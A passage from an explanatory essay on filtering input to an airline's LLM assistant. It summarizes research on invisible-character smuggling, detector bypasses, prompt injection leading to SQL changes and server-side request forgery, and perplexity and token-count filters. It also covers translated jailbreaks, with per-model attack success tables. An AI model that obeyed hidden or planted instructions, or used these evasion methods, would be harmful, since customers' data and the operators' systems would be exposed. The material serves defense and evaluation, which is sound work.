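| Zero-width joiners, tags, variation selectors | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| "H3110" for "Hello" | Unchanged | Unchanged |

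Normalization alone therefore leaves hidden text and most look-alike characters in place. Here it serves to reduce the number of spellings that the later steps have to handle.

The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". If a passenger writes that a bag weighs 23½ kg, NFKC changes the weight to 231⁄2 kg, which looks like half of 231. The airline can avoid this by passing the text to the model in NFC and running its input check on both that text and an NFKC copy.

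The Unicode Consortium sorts characters into general categories such as letters, numbers, symbols and punctuation. Zero-width characters and tags belong to the format category, but Unicode puts variation selectors among the combining marks, along with ordinary accents. A filter that deletes only format characters therefore misses variation selectors. A separate property, Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, covers all three and is a better basis for the filter.

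The program has to delete invisible characters before it checks the text. Otherwise an invisible character can split a forbidden word so that the check misses it, and the deletion then restores the word. Deleting a character can also leave a letter next to an accent that normalization would have merged with it, so the program should normalize again at the end.

Look-alike letters need a different method, and the Unicode Consortium describes one in *Unicode Security Mechanisms*. A program computes a "skeleton" of a string by splitting accents from letters, dropping ignorable characters, replacing each remaining character with a single character that represents all its look-alikes, and splitting off accents again. Two strings with the same skeleton are easily confused.

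Skeletons are only for comparing strings. The digit 1 becomes the letter l, for example, so a booking reference rewritten this way would no longer match any booking. The table of look-alikes covers about 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. A developer who uses both the table and NFKC has to decide which result to trust for those 31 characters.

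A rule about scripts is simpler for ordinary messages. An airline that serves customers only in English and Spanish can accept just the Latin letters those languages use. If it also serves customers in Russian, it can flag any word that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters, though "scope" spelled entirely with Cyrillic lookalikes would still pass.

### Altered characters against six detectors

Many applications check input with a trained detector, which altered characters can mislead. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, altered 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks in twelve ways and sent them to six commercial and open detectors. On average across the twelve alterations, Vijil's detector labelled 88% of the injections harmless, ProtectAI's first version 77%, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield 72%, Meta's Prompt Guard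 70% and ProtectAI's second version 20%. Nvidia's detector, which the researchers tested only on jailbreaks, labelled 73% of them harmless.

The alterations don't account for all of these misses. Azure's detector caught only 59% of unaltered injections, and ProtectAI's first version caught 38%. Meta's detector shows the effect of the alterations more clearly, because it caught almost every unaltered injection.

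This study counted an attack as successful if the detector judged it harmless, whether or not a model would then obey it. This matters most for the two alterations that got injections past the detector most often, which hide the text completely in variation selectors or tags. Graves found that models rarely follow instructions hidden in tags without a hint, so many of these attacks would have got past the detector and then achieved nothing. Swapping letters for digits is more worrying, since a model can often read the result without any tool.

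Hackett and colleagues did not test whether cleaning the text first would have helped, but the way each alteration works gives a good idea.

| Alteration | Injections missed | Jailbreaks missed | What would undo or block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text hidden in variation selectors | 100% | 100% | Deleting invisible characters |
| Text hidden in tags | 90% | 82% | Deleting invisible characters |
| Zero-width characters between letters | 44–76% | 44–76% | Deleting invisible characters |
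| Full-width letters | 44–76% | 44–76% | NFKC |
| Look-alike letters | 44–76% | 44–76% | A list of accepted letters, or skeletons |
| Upside-down letters | 64% | 100% | A list of accepted letters |
| Digits in place of letters | 81% | 95% | None of these |
| Reversed text | 79% | 99% | None of these |
| Missing letters | 27% | 8% | None of these |

The researchers give the 44–76% range for a group of five alterations. The other two in that group add accents or underlining. A list of accepted characters can block the underlining, but it must allow some accents if the airline has Spanish-speaking customers. The twelfth alteration puts a space between every two letters, which no character rule can block.

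Standard normalization would have undone one of the twelve alterations, and deleting invisible characters would have dealt with three more. Whether another four get through depends on which letters the application accepts. Like Base64 and simple ciphers, the remaining four use ordinary characters in an unusual arrangement, so they pass even a strict character rule.

Cleaning the text would also help some detectors far more than others. When Hackett and colleagues instead used automated methods to change the wording or spelling of injections, the second version of ProtectAI's detector missed 68%, far more than it had missed with altered characters. Meta's detector missed only 3%. It was vulnerable mainly to altered characters, and a few lines of code that clean the text before it reaches the detector could largely fix that.

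### Invisible characters in phishing mail

Attackers now use tag characters on a large scale, though not against language models. Microsoft (2026) had written a rule to find tag characters in email, expecting to catch hidden instructions for AI assistants. On February 8, 2026 the rule matched about 21,000 messages, and the next day it matched more than 1.3 million. The campaign continued at high volume for about three months, with up to 2.37 million messages a day. (The peak was on either February 11 or 26, since TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* notes that Microsoft's post gives both dates.)

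The messages advertised business loans and contained no hidden instructions. The sender had put a single invisible tag in the middle of words such as "funding", so a recipient would see the normal word, but a filter searching for that exact string would not find it. A trained classifier might also receive unfamiliar tokens in place of a familiar one.

The tags didn't help the sender much. Microsoft reports that it flagged over 99% of the messages using layers that didn't depend on detecting the tags, such as the reputation of the sender and of linked websites, authentication checks and trained classifiers. Microsoft can also render a message and read it with OCR, which leaves out the tags. An airline's chat assistant usually has no comparable evidence about who is typing, so it depends much more on the text itself.

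Microsoft's main advice is to "normalize before you match". It uses "normalize" more broadly than the Unicode standard does, because none of the four standard forms would have removed the tag from "funding". A developer who only calls a library's normalization function would therefore leave the tag in place. The program must also delete the tag, not replace it with a space, which would leave "fun ding".

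Tag characters are rare in legitimate email, so they are a useful warning sign, which is a good reason to log what the cleaning step removes. But the first version of Microsoft's rule also matched ordinary messages containing the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. After Microsoft excluded those emoji, most of the remaining matches before February came from mail security systems and researchers testing the technique.

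### Why an ASCII-only rule is too blunt

The simplest character rule accepts only the 95 printable ASCII characters. A developer can write it in one line, and it blocks every invisible character and every look-alike from another script, but it makes the assistant unusable in most of the world's languages.

Deleting disallowed characters can be worse than rejecting the message, because the customer may never find out that the text was changed. In Portuguese, deleting the "ã" from "não" ("not") leaves "no" ("in the"), so a passenger's statement that they did not board a flight could be misread.

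Accepting all letters but no invisible characters is much less harmful, but it still damages text. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* gives three examples of words that need zero-width characters:

- A Persian word means "a letter" with a non-joiner in it and "names" without one.
- The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without its non-joiner.
- The name of Sri Lanka, written in Sinhala, needs a joiner for its first part to look right.

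The last would come up often for an airline that flies to Colombo. Deleting these characters also breaks emoji. Many are several emoji linked by joiners, so deleting the joiners turns one picture of a family into a row of separate people, and deleting the tags from the Welsh flag leaves a plain black one.

Deleting disallowed characters does almost no harm in an English-language assistant, and the model may well still interpret a misspelled word or a broken emoji correctly. In Persian, however, the deletion can produce another real word, and the model cannot detect that a character is missing.

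### Banning every invisible character or only known codes

Because of this damage, Graves recommends that filters target the specific patterns that hidden codes use rather than wider categories. Such a filter might delete tags outside the three flags and any long run of zero-width characters. No ordinary word contains 96 zero-width characters in a row, so the filter would almost never affect a legitimate message.

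This approach is a blocklist, so it misses any characters not on its list. A filter built for the two codes in *Reverse CAPTCHA* would miss text hidden with variation selectors, the alteration that got past every detector in the study by Hackett and colleagues. An attacker could also break up a long run by spreading the characters between visible letters.

The Unicode Consortium's rules for names and identifiers suggest a better approach: delete invisible characters by default and allow them only where they have a function. A zero-width non-joiner may stand between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian. In Indic scripts, a zero-width joiner or non-joiner may follow a virama, the sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel. Neither is allowed between Latin letters, where it has no function. The application can accept emoji from a published list of valid sequences.

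| Rule | Hidden text that still gets through | Honest text that it damages |
|---|---|---|
| Printable ASCII only | None in invisible characters | Accented names, other scripts, all emoji |
| Delete all invisible characters | None in invisible characters | Some Persian and Indic words, line breaks in Thai and Khmer, many emoji |
| Delete only known codes | Any code not on the list | Almost none |
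| Allow invisible characters only in listed contexts | Very little | Rare uses outside those contexts |

The Consortium wrote its contexts for identifiers, so they don't cover everything in prose, such as zero-width spaces in Thai. They also allow too much in Tamil, where most of the permitted sequences make no visible difference, and the Consortium suggests a tighter rule for that script. Within these contexts, an attacker can still hide perhaps one bit wherever a joiner is optional, so hiding "Reply VIOLET" would take around 96 such places in the visible text.

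Which invisible characters an application should delete depends on who wrote the text. If an airline's customers write only in English and Spanish, it can delete every invisible character from their messages, except those in valid emoji, without losing anything that matters. Emails from partner hotels in Tehran or Colombo may be in Persian or Sinhala, which use some invisible characters in ordinary spelling, so those emails need a rule that allows these characters only in the contexts where they belong.

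## Where prose ends and code begins

Once the airline has cleaned up the characters in a message, it might also want to refuse anything that looks like a program. Customers don't need to write code to report a lost bag, and some jailbreaks disguise a harmful request as a programming task. But the airline needs a definition of code to enforce this rule, and the three most natural definitions classify a lot of ordinary text differently.

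### Three definitions of code

The grammar definition counts text as code if a formal grammar accepts it. A formal grammar is a finite set of rules that determines which strings belong to a language, so a program can apply this definition without judgment. The developer still has to choose which grammars count, and some accept ordinary text. The word "refund" is a valid expression in the programming language Python, which treats it as a variable name. Every possible string is a valid document in Markdown, the notation many chat programs use for bold text and lists.

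Under the execution definition, text is code if a machine executes it. This is closer to what worries a security team, but whether text counts as code then depends on where it ends up as well as what it contains.

The direction definition counts text as code if it directs a process, whether a machine or a person carries out that process. This includes every useful program and also knitting patterns.

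| Text | Does a formal grammar accept it? | Does a machine execute it? | Does it direct a process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | No | No | Yes, cooking |
| Pseudocode | No | Not directly | Yes, programming |
| Spreadsheet formula | Yes | Yes, inside a spreadsheet | Yes |
| JSON field holding a paragraph | Yes, whatever the paragraph | No | Depends on the paragraph |
| Comment in source code | Yes | No | Often, a programmer's work |
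| Contract clause | No | No | Yes, what the parties do |
| Sentence in a controlled natural language | In the more precise languages | In some systems | Depends on the sentence |

Like a program, a recipe has inputs, ordered steps and even loops, such as stirring until the sauce thickens. Pseudocode, the informal sketch of a program that developers write for each other, is even closer to code, but it has no fixed grammar and an ordinary computer can't run it.

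A formula such as =SUM(B2:B9) meets all three definitions inside a spreadsheet but does nothing in a chat window. If the airline's staff later export customers' messages to a spreadsheet, a message that begins with an equals sign may become a working formula.

JSON is a common text format that stores data in named fields. A complaint wrapped in JSON meets the grammar definition because the grammar allows almost any text between the quotation marks. A ban on JSON would therefore reject a harmless complaint because of its format. Requiring JSON would still let through an injection written as a paragraph inside a field.

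Comments are notes in source code that programmers often use to tell the next programmer what to do. The grammar accepts them, but the compiler discards them, so they never run. A contract clause has conditions and consequences, such as a payment if the airline cancels at short notice, and people carry it out.

None of the definitions gives the airline a workable rule. The grammar definition catches harmless text, and the airline can't apply the execution definition without knowing every program that will later handle the message. The direction definition would reject "please refund my ticket".

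### English that parses as logic

Controlled natural languages show that prose and code overlap. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) defines one as a constructed language based on a single natural language, with tighter limits on vocabulary, grammar or meaning, that speakers of the natural language can still largely understand. It lists 100 based on English, the earliest from 1930.

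Kuhn scores languages from 1 to 5 on several scales, including precision and naturalness. Ordinary English gets 1 for precision and 5 for naturalness, and propositional logic gets the reverse. Attempto Controlled English gets 4 for both. Any English speaker can read its sentence "Every continent that is not Antarctica contains at least 2 countries", and a program can translate it into first-order logic. Sentences of the form "Every A is a B" are even more precise. They are still good English, and a few lines are enough to define their grammar and exact meaning.

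Some of these languages are also used to direct work. Ford developed one called SLANG for assembly instructions, with sentences such as "APPLY GREASE TO RUBBER O-RING AND CORE OPENING". Software parses the instructions, lists the parts required and calculates the labor time, and a worker carries them out. SBVR Structured English gives a formal meaning to contract-like business rules, such as one requiring a credit card before a rental company assigns a car. A system called Drafter-II converts English instructions for a diary into a program and runs it. Kuhn excludes the programming language COBOL, which uses English words, because its statements don't really follow English grammar.

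The more precise languages in the survey tended to be less natural, with a rank correlation of −0.67. But Kuhn found that they form "one single cloud" between English and logic, with no gap where a rule could separate prose from code.

The airline could instead require customers to write in a controlled language with a formal grammar, which a recognizer can check, but this would demand a lot from them. Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, had a 30-lesson course to teach foreign mechanics to understand its controlled English. The company dropped the language in 1982, partly because it couldn't enforce its guidelines in its own documents. Also, only the parser's output has the exact meaning, so if the airline passes the sentence itself to a language model, the model will interpret it like any other English.

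### Machine code disguised as English

The examples so far look roughly like what they are, but *English Shellcode* (Mason, Small and colleagues, 2009) showed that a program can look like English text. Shellcode is machine code that an attacker inserts into a running program, often to take control of the computer. Many defenses at the time tried to detect it by checking whether incoming data looked more like instructions than text.

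Computers store both instructions and text as bytes, so the same bytes can be both. On the Intel processors that Mason and colleagues studied, the lowercase letters p to z are conditional jumps, and the phrase "Shake Shake Shake!" is also six valid instructions. But English text can form only a limited set of instructions, with no direct way to add two numbers or repeat a step.

The researchers got around this by writing a small decoder that starts with instructions available in English text and builds the missing ones as it runs. To hide the decoder in sentences, they used a statistical model trained on about 15,000 Wikipedia articles and 27,000 books to propose each next word, and a test program ran each candidate text to check whether it did what the decoder needed. The search kept the best 20,000 candidates at each step, then continued in the same way to encode the attacker's program.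 The process usually took less than an hour.

One piece of English shellcode begins "There is a major center of economic activity, such as Star Trek". It is 2,054 bytes long and does nothing except exit. Mason and colleagues also sorted the bytes of several kinds of shellcode by the type of instruction they represent, and did the same for 500 random Wikipedia articles. The English shellcode had the mix of instruction types closest to that of the Wikipedia articles.

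They acknowledge that the text is distinguishable from real prose, and a person would notice that it makes no sense. Part of the reason may be that their model chose each word based on only the previous four. The attack also needs a separate flaw that makes the processor run the text. Still, text that reads as bad English can run as a working program, so its appearance isn't enough to determine what it does.

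### Any sentence can act as code for a model

The airline's assistant uses a language model trained to follow instructions in ordinary language. A customer can give it a command, such as "Translate my complaint into Spanish," but a statement such as "My flight to Porto was cancelled this morning" can also cause it to look up a booking and offer a refund. Changing "cancelled" to "delayed" may lead to a different action, much as changing a value in a program can.

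Giving a model tools also changes the execution column of the table above. If it can run Python, it can turn pseudocode into a program and run it. If it can issue vouchers, it can carry out a clause in the airline's compensation policy. A coding assistant also reads the comments in source code, which the compiler still discards.

A model doesn't execute sentences the way a processor executes instructions. It may misread a sentence, refuse it or respond differently the next time. This unreliability makes prose a poor programming language for an honest developer, but it is much less of a problem for an attacker, who can keep trying and may need only one success.

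A better objection is that if every sentence is code, the word "code" no longer distinguishes anything. This is true for language models, but the word is still useful for other machines. A program can check whether a string is SQL that a particular database will run, but the text that a language model will act on includes every message the airline built the assistant to receive.

### Prose that becomes SQL, HTML or a shell command

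A ban on code stops a customer from pasting a database command into the chat, but the model can still write code itself. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022) reports that attackers could manipulate five popular applications, including ChatGPT, into producing potentially harmful SQL.

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) tested this on a job-listings site with a chatbot. The model turned each visitor's question into an SQL query, a toolkit called LangChain ran the query, and the model put the result into words. The chatbot's database account could read and change every table. The researchers asked the chatbot in plain English to change another user's phone number and to show everything in the table of users. With GPT-3.5 and LangChain's standard prompt, both requests worked in all 30 attempts. The researchers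 then added rules against such queries to the prompt, but found other wordings that got past the rules every time.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe eight classic web vulnerabilities that an attacker can reach through a model. In most of them, the model's output goes to a component that trusts it:

- A browser can run a script in the model's answer. In a 2024 demonstration against DeepSeek's chat site, the user's message contained the script only in encoded form, and the model decoded it.
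- A template engine, which fills in web pages, can execute expressions in the answer.
- A shell, which runs operating system commands, can receive an extra command. The security company Snyk showed how a sentence planted in a project file could get a coding assistant to add one whenever it used a particular cloud tool.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that the underlying flaw is usually in the receiving component. The model gives an attacker a new way to reach it.

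The researchers built TicketOracle, a concert site with an assistant whose only tool fetched web addresses. The site also had an administrative interface that only its own server could reach. An attacker, who could write to the assistant or post a concert review, tried to make the assistant fetch an administrative address, which is called server-side request forgery. The researchers ran each attack ten times on seven models in April 2026. In the first four attacks, the attacker wrote to the assistant directly, and the assistant's prompt had no rules about addresses. In the last, the attacker planted a review, and the prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the assistant to refuse all others. The table shows how many of the ten attempts succeeded.

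| Attack | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3 Coder 480B | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-oss 120B | GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an open port | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Leak user records | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Change or delete data | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Change data with no visible reply | 10 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planted review, despite rules | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

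The rules in the prompt blocked all the direct attacks on every model. With the rules in place, the planted review's successes rose from six to ten on Llama and fell from five to zero on GPT-oss. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the rules made Llama more vulnerable. But the review in the second test also contained a fake notice that the rules had changed, which could explain the increase. The ten trials were also run in one conversation, so they weren't independent.

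The attacker supplied the full web address in every trial, so a ban on addresses in messages and reviews would have stopped these attacks. The experiment didn't test whether a model would construct the address from a description.

A real case from 2025 that they describe needed no code or address. Someone asked a shop's chatbot for the contact details on an order, giving only its number, and the chatbot returned another customer's email address. The order numbers had a fixed prefix and six digits, so there were only a million to try. A strict form with an order-number field would have let the same request through, because the shop's system didn't check that the person asking owned the order.

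The airline can get more from a code check by moving it to the model's output. The model's query is SQL, so a program can parse it and reject anything except reads from approved tables. Parameterized queries aren't enough here, because the model writes the command itself. For web addresses, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application take only an event's identifier from the model and build the address itself.

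### The argument from Rice's theorem

Some applications have to accept code, such as an assistant for the airline's own programmers. They might hope to check what a program does before letting it reach the model. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no general check can do this. Their argument has five steps:

1. A provider permits some strings and forbids others. When a string describes a program, the decision depends on the program's behavior, however its author wrote it.
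2. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any algorithm. "Program" can therefore mean a description of a Turing machine, and "behavior" the set of inputs that the machine accepts.
3. The provider permits some behaviors and forbids others, since otherwise there would be nothing to check.
4. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, proves that for any such division, no algorithm can correctly classify every program.
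5. An algorithm can decide whether a string describes a Turing machine. A perfect check for all strings would therefore give a perfect check for programs, which Rice's theorem rules out.

An example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a program runs a long calculation and then deletes every booking. The program is harmful only if the calculation finishes. A check that could classify all such programs would also reveal whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that in every case.

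Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems, where inputs have a maximum length and computers have finite memory. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible states, so a checker could in principle run a program on a given input until it stopped or repeated a state. But even 1,000 bits allow about 10³⁰¹ states. The researchers point to virus detection as evidence that judging a program's behavior remains hard in practice, especially when its author tries to avoid detection.

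A later version of the argument, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), summarizes it more broadly as showing that no algorithm can universally determine whether text is permissible. This is true of a check that must handle every possible program. But a question about a lost bag could still be easy to classify, and the theorem doesn't show how often a check will fail on the messages an airline receives.

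Glukhov and colleagues also note that when an input contains programmatic instructions, the only way to determine the outcome is to run the model. An application can often do this and inspect the model's proposed actions before allowing them, since a model with an output limit always stops.

### Rejecting what a check cannot decide

Rice's theorem rules out a check that is always right, but a check can still be safe if all its errors are false rejections. Schwartzbach's *Lecture Notes on Static Analysis* explains how software tools have long worked this way. A type checker, for example, accepts a program only if it can show that the program will never do things like add a number to a memory address, so it rejects some harmless programs.

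In Schwartzbach's example, a function receives a memory address, ignores it, calls itself with the number 2 and adds one to the result. The program never does arithmetic on the address, but the checker rejects it because the same variable holds an address in one call and a number in the other. The simplest safe check rejects every program, so the engineering problem is to accept as many safe programs as possible.

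Linux uses a check like this on eBPF programs, which developers load into the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), a verifier must prove that a program is safe on every execution path before the kernel runs it.

This creates extra work for developers. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers had made to get programs past the verifier. All 72 original programs were safe, and in 27 cases the developers had to break a large program into smaller ones. These were all known rejections, so the figures don't show how often the verifier rejects safe programs. Better analysis can reduce this work. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) presents an improved verifier that accepted five safe programs the standard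 one had rejected, and still rejected all 1,514 test programs it was supposed to reject.

The verifier can prove properties of a program because each instruction is exactly defined, as is a safe memory access. A sentence's effect on a language model has no such definition. If the airline accepted only messages that it could prove harmless to its assistant, it would have to reject nearly all free text.

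Input checks can also fail for a reason that doesn't depend on unlimited memory. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, no check that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. The attacker hides an instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the check doesn't, then encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt.

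The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. Ordinary assistants do not search users' word choices for puzzles. Ball and colleagues still see the result as a warning against relying on input checks, because attacks in cryptography that looked artificial have later worked in practice.

The theorem also requires innocent prompts to vary widely, because the attacker needs many plausible wordings to encode a puzzle. A customer's free-text message easily meets this condition, but a date field holds only 8.5 bits, far too few for a puzzle.

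## Accepting only ordinary prose in listed languages

No grammar separates prose from code, so an airline that wants only ordinary prose in English or Spanish has to rely on statistics. Its application could run three tests on each message:

1. A language identifier estimates which language the message is in, and the application rejects the message unless the answer is clearly English or Spanish.
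2. The application divides the number of characters by the number of tokens. Encoded text usually scores low.
3. A small language model measures how predictable the text is. Gibberish is very hard to predict.

Each test produces a score, and the developer chooses the cutoff for rejecting a message. A stricter cutoff blocks more attacks but also rejects more messages from legitimate customers.

### Perplexity

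Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model goes through the text one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

This is the same as multiplying the n probabilities together and taking the nth root of one divided by the product.

Suppose a model splits "My bag is lost" into four tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.2. The product is 0.0005, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.0005, or about 6.7. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among 6.7 equally likely tokens. If the last token were a random fragment with a probability of one in a million, the perplexity would be about 141. At the end of a 40-token message that was otherwise just as predictable, the same fragment would raise the perplexity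 only to about 9. A filter can therefore miss a little gibberish in a long message or reject a short message because of one odd word.

Researchers proposed perplexity filters in 2023 to stop jailbreaks made with GCG, the gradient-based attack on text. GCG adds a suffix, usually a jumble of punctuation and word fragments, to a harmful request. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated about 1,400 of these prompts and scored them with GPT-2, a small 2019 model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. A classifier that used both perplexity and length caught 355 of the 359 working suffix attacks in its test set, but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

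In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two perplexity filters, one on the whole prompt and one on windows of 10 tokens. The windows prevent a long message from diluting the perplexity of a short suffix. Both filters caught essentially every GCG attack. The researchers set the limit at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the whole-prompt filter passed all of those requests by design.

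Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the filter and optimized for both low perplexity and a successful jailbreak. The attacker could get past the whole-prompt filter almost every time, but only 20% of the attacks got past the windowed filter, and by that point the suffix worked about as well as no suffix. They concluded that the optimizers of the time could not meet both goals.

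Better optimizers could soon write readable attack suffixes. *AutoDAN* (2023) describes a method whose suffixes had a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for normal user prompts. A perplexity filter would have had to reject more than 90% of normal prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) also reports suffixes with much lower perplexity than natural prompts.

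The same limit applies to injections in documents. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, in a test on emails retrieved by an assistant, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produces readable text. The filter is still useful because it forces attackers to use slower or newer methods, but it can't stop attackers who write ordinary prose.

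### Characters per token

An application can detect many encodings without running a second model. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pairs that appear together most often in a large body of text. Common words become single tokens. An encoded word rarely appeared in that text, so the tokenizer splits it into short pieces.

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives the example of a 613-character passage from a speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits it into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher shifts each letter three places along the alphabet, the passage still has 613 characters but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

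The researchers collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets, on subjects including science, ethical decisions and a video game. They encoded every prompt in five ways: binary, Base64, the Caesar cipher, reversed text and digits in place of letters. For each of four tokenizers, they chose the limit that best separated ordinary prompts from encoded ones.

| Tokenizer | Limit, in characters per token | Accuracy on reversed text | Accuracy on each of the other four encodings |
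|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% |

This catches some of the text that a character filter misses. When the whole prompt is encoded, the count catches nearly all text that is reversed or has digits in place of letters. Perplexity scores from three small models did worse and did not clearly separate these prompts from ordinary ones.

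An attacker can also put an encoded passage inside a normal message, where the surrounding text raises the average. Zychlinski and Kainan found that the count works on texts as short as about three tokens, so they suggest applying it to a sliding window of five. They give an example of this but no error rates. A five-token window could easily flag a booking reference, because a tokenizer is likely to split that into very short pieces too.

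### Language identification

A typical language identifier checks how common a message's short letter sequences are in each language it supports. For example, "ção" is common in Portuguese and "the" in English. The identifier then returns the most likely language and a confidence score.

The language identifier always picks one of its languages, even when the text is in none of them, so the airline would need a minimum confidence score as well as a list of accepted languages. Short messages are hard to classify. "No" is a word in English, Spanish and Italian, and a reply with only a surname and a flight number isn't in any language.

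*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a study of multilingual jailbreaks, used the language identifier langdetect to filter out incoherent model responses. It discarded a response if the detected language was neither the expected one nor English, if the confidence was below 0.3, or if the response had fewer than 20 characters. An airline couldn't apply the same length limit to customers' messages, because "Refund please" has only 13 characters. The study tested only models' responses, so it doesn't show how many customers' messages a language identifier would reject.

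### Honest messages that fail the tests

Jain and colleagues measured false rejections by running their filters on ordinary instructions from a public benchmark. They scored the instructions with five open models from 2023.

| Test | Honest text | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole prompt | Ordinary instructions | 6.3% on average, 2.7% to 11.1% depending on the model |
| Perplexity in 10-token windows | The same instructions | 8.9% on average, 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model |
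| Characters per token | English prompts from seven datasets | At most 0.4% to 1.2%, depending on the tokenizer |

Zychlinski and Kainan report only accuracy, so the last row is calculated from their results. For each encoding, they used equal numbers of ordinary and encoded prompts. If the accuracy was 99.6%, the filter rejected at most 0.8% of the ordinary prompts, which would happen if all its errors were of that kind. The rate may be higher on new messages, because they seem to have chosen each limit using the same prompts they tested it on.

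An airline that receives 1,000 honest messages a day would turn away about 63 of them with the whole-prompt perplexity filter, and at most 12 with a filter that counts characters per token. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to reject around one in ten prompts. They suggest passing suspicious prompts to other defenses instead, and an airline could send them to staff.

Spelling mistakes can raise perplexity a lot. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2's perplexity is 137 for "This film is good" and 237 for "This film is bad", but 1,045 for "This film is goodd". Alon and Kamfonas found that the best single limit for catching GCG attacks was about 1,000, so a filter with that limit would reject this harmless sentence because of one extra letter. A customer typing on a phone in a departure lounge will often make such mistakes.

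Alon and Kamfonas found that the harmless prompts with the highest scores were single words and short phrases, particularly those containing code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or words from other languages. Some scored ten times as high as the attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini* also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can cause false positives.

This doesn't make perplexity a good way to enforce a ban on code, because the score depends on what the scoring model has learned. A newer model trained on far more code than GPT-2 would probably predict a well-written program easily. Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test source code or misspelled text, so it is unclear how often their filter would reject either.

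Both tests also work less well outside English. A model trained mainly on English will predict good Spanish poorly, so the airline would need a scoring model trained on both languages, and probably a separate limit for each. The characters-per-token test fails on Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text scores as low as encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan handle this by adding GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits a single Chinese or Arabic character into several meaningless pieces. If the pieces contain more characters in total than the message does, the message is in another script, and the application can skip the test.

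That solution doesn't help with less common languages that use the Latin alphabet, such as Yoruba or Zulu. A tokenizer that has seen little text in a language tends to split its words into short pieces, as it does with a cipher. If the airline adds one of these languages to its list, it will have to set a new limit by measuring real messages.

### Why translation gets past safety training

Language restrictions mainly defend against translated jailbreaks, which exploit gaps in safety training. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) explains why this training is mostly in English. Native speakers who can write and judge harmful requests are expensive and slow to recruit. Machine translation is cheaper but misses local slurs, groups and events. Models can produce examples in bulk, but they often refuse to write or even translate harmful text.

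The input check may also work less well in languages other than English. Ifebi and colleagues translated models' responses into English before scoring them with WildGuard, a widely used safety classifier, because WildGuard is less reliable in other languages.

Their study also examined the activations of three small open models when requests weren't in English. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, and that a model refuses when they point far enough that way. Ifebi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect harmful requests from the activations. For Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the classifiers worked well even where the models often complied. The models had represented the harm, but not in a way that pushed the activations far enough toward refusal. For Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers did little better than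 chance in the later layers, so the information about harm was itself weak there.

In 2023, translation alone was an effective attack. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) cites a test from that period by Deng and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 gave harmful responses to 83% of requests in Kiswahili. Yong and colleagues found that translating a request into a language with little training data worked about as well as more elaborate jailbreaks.

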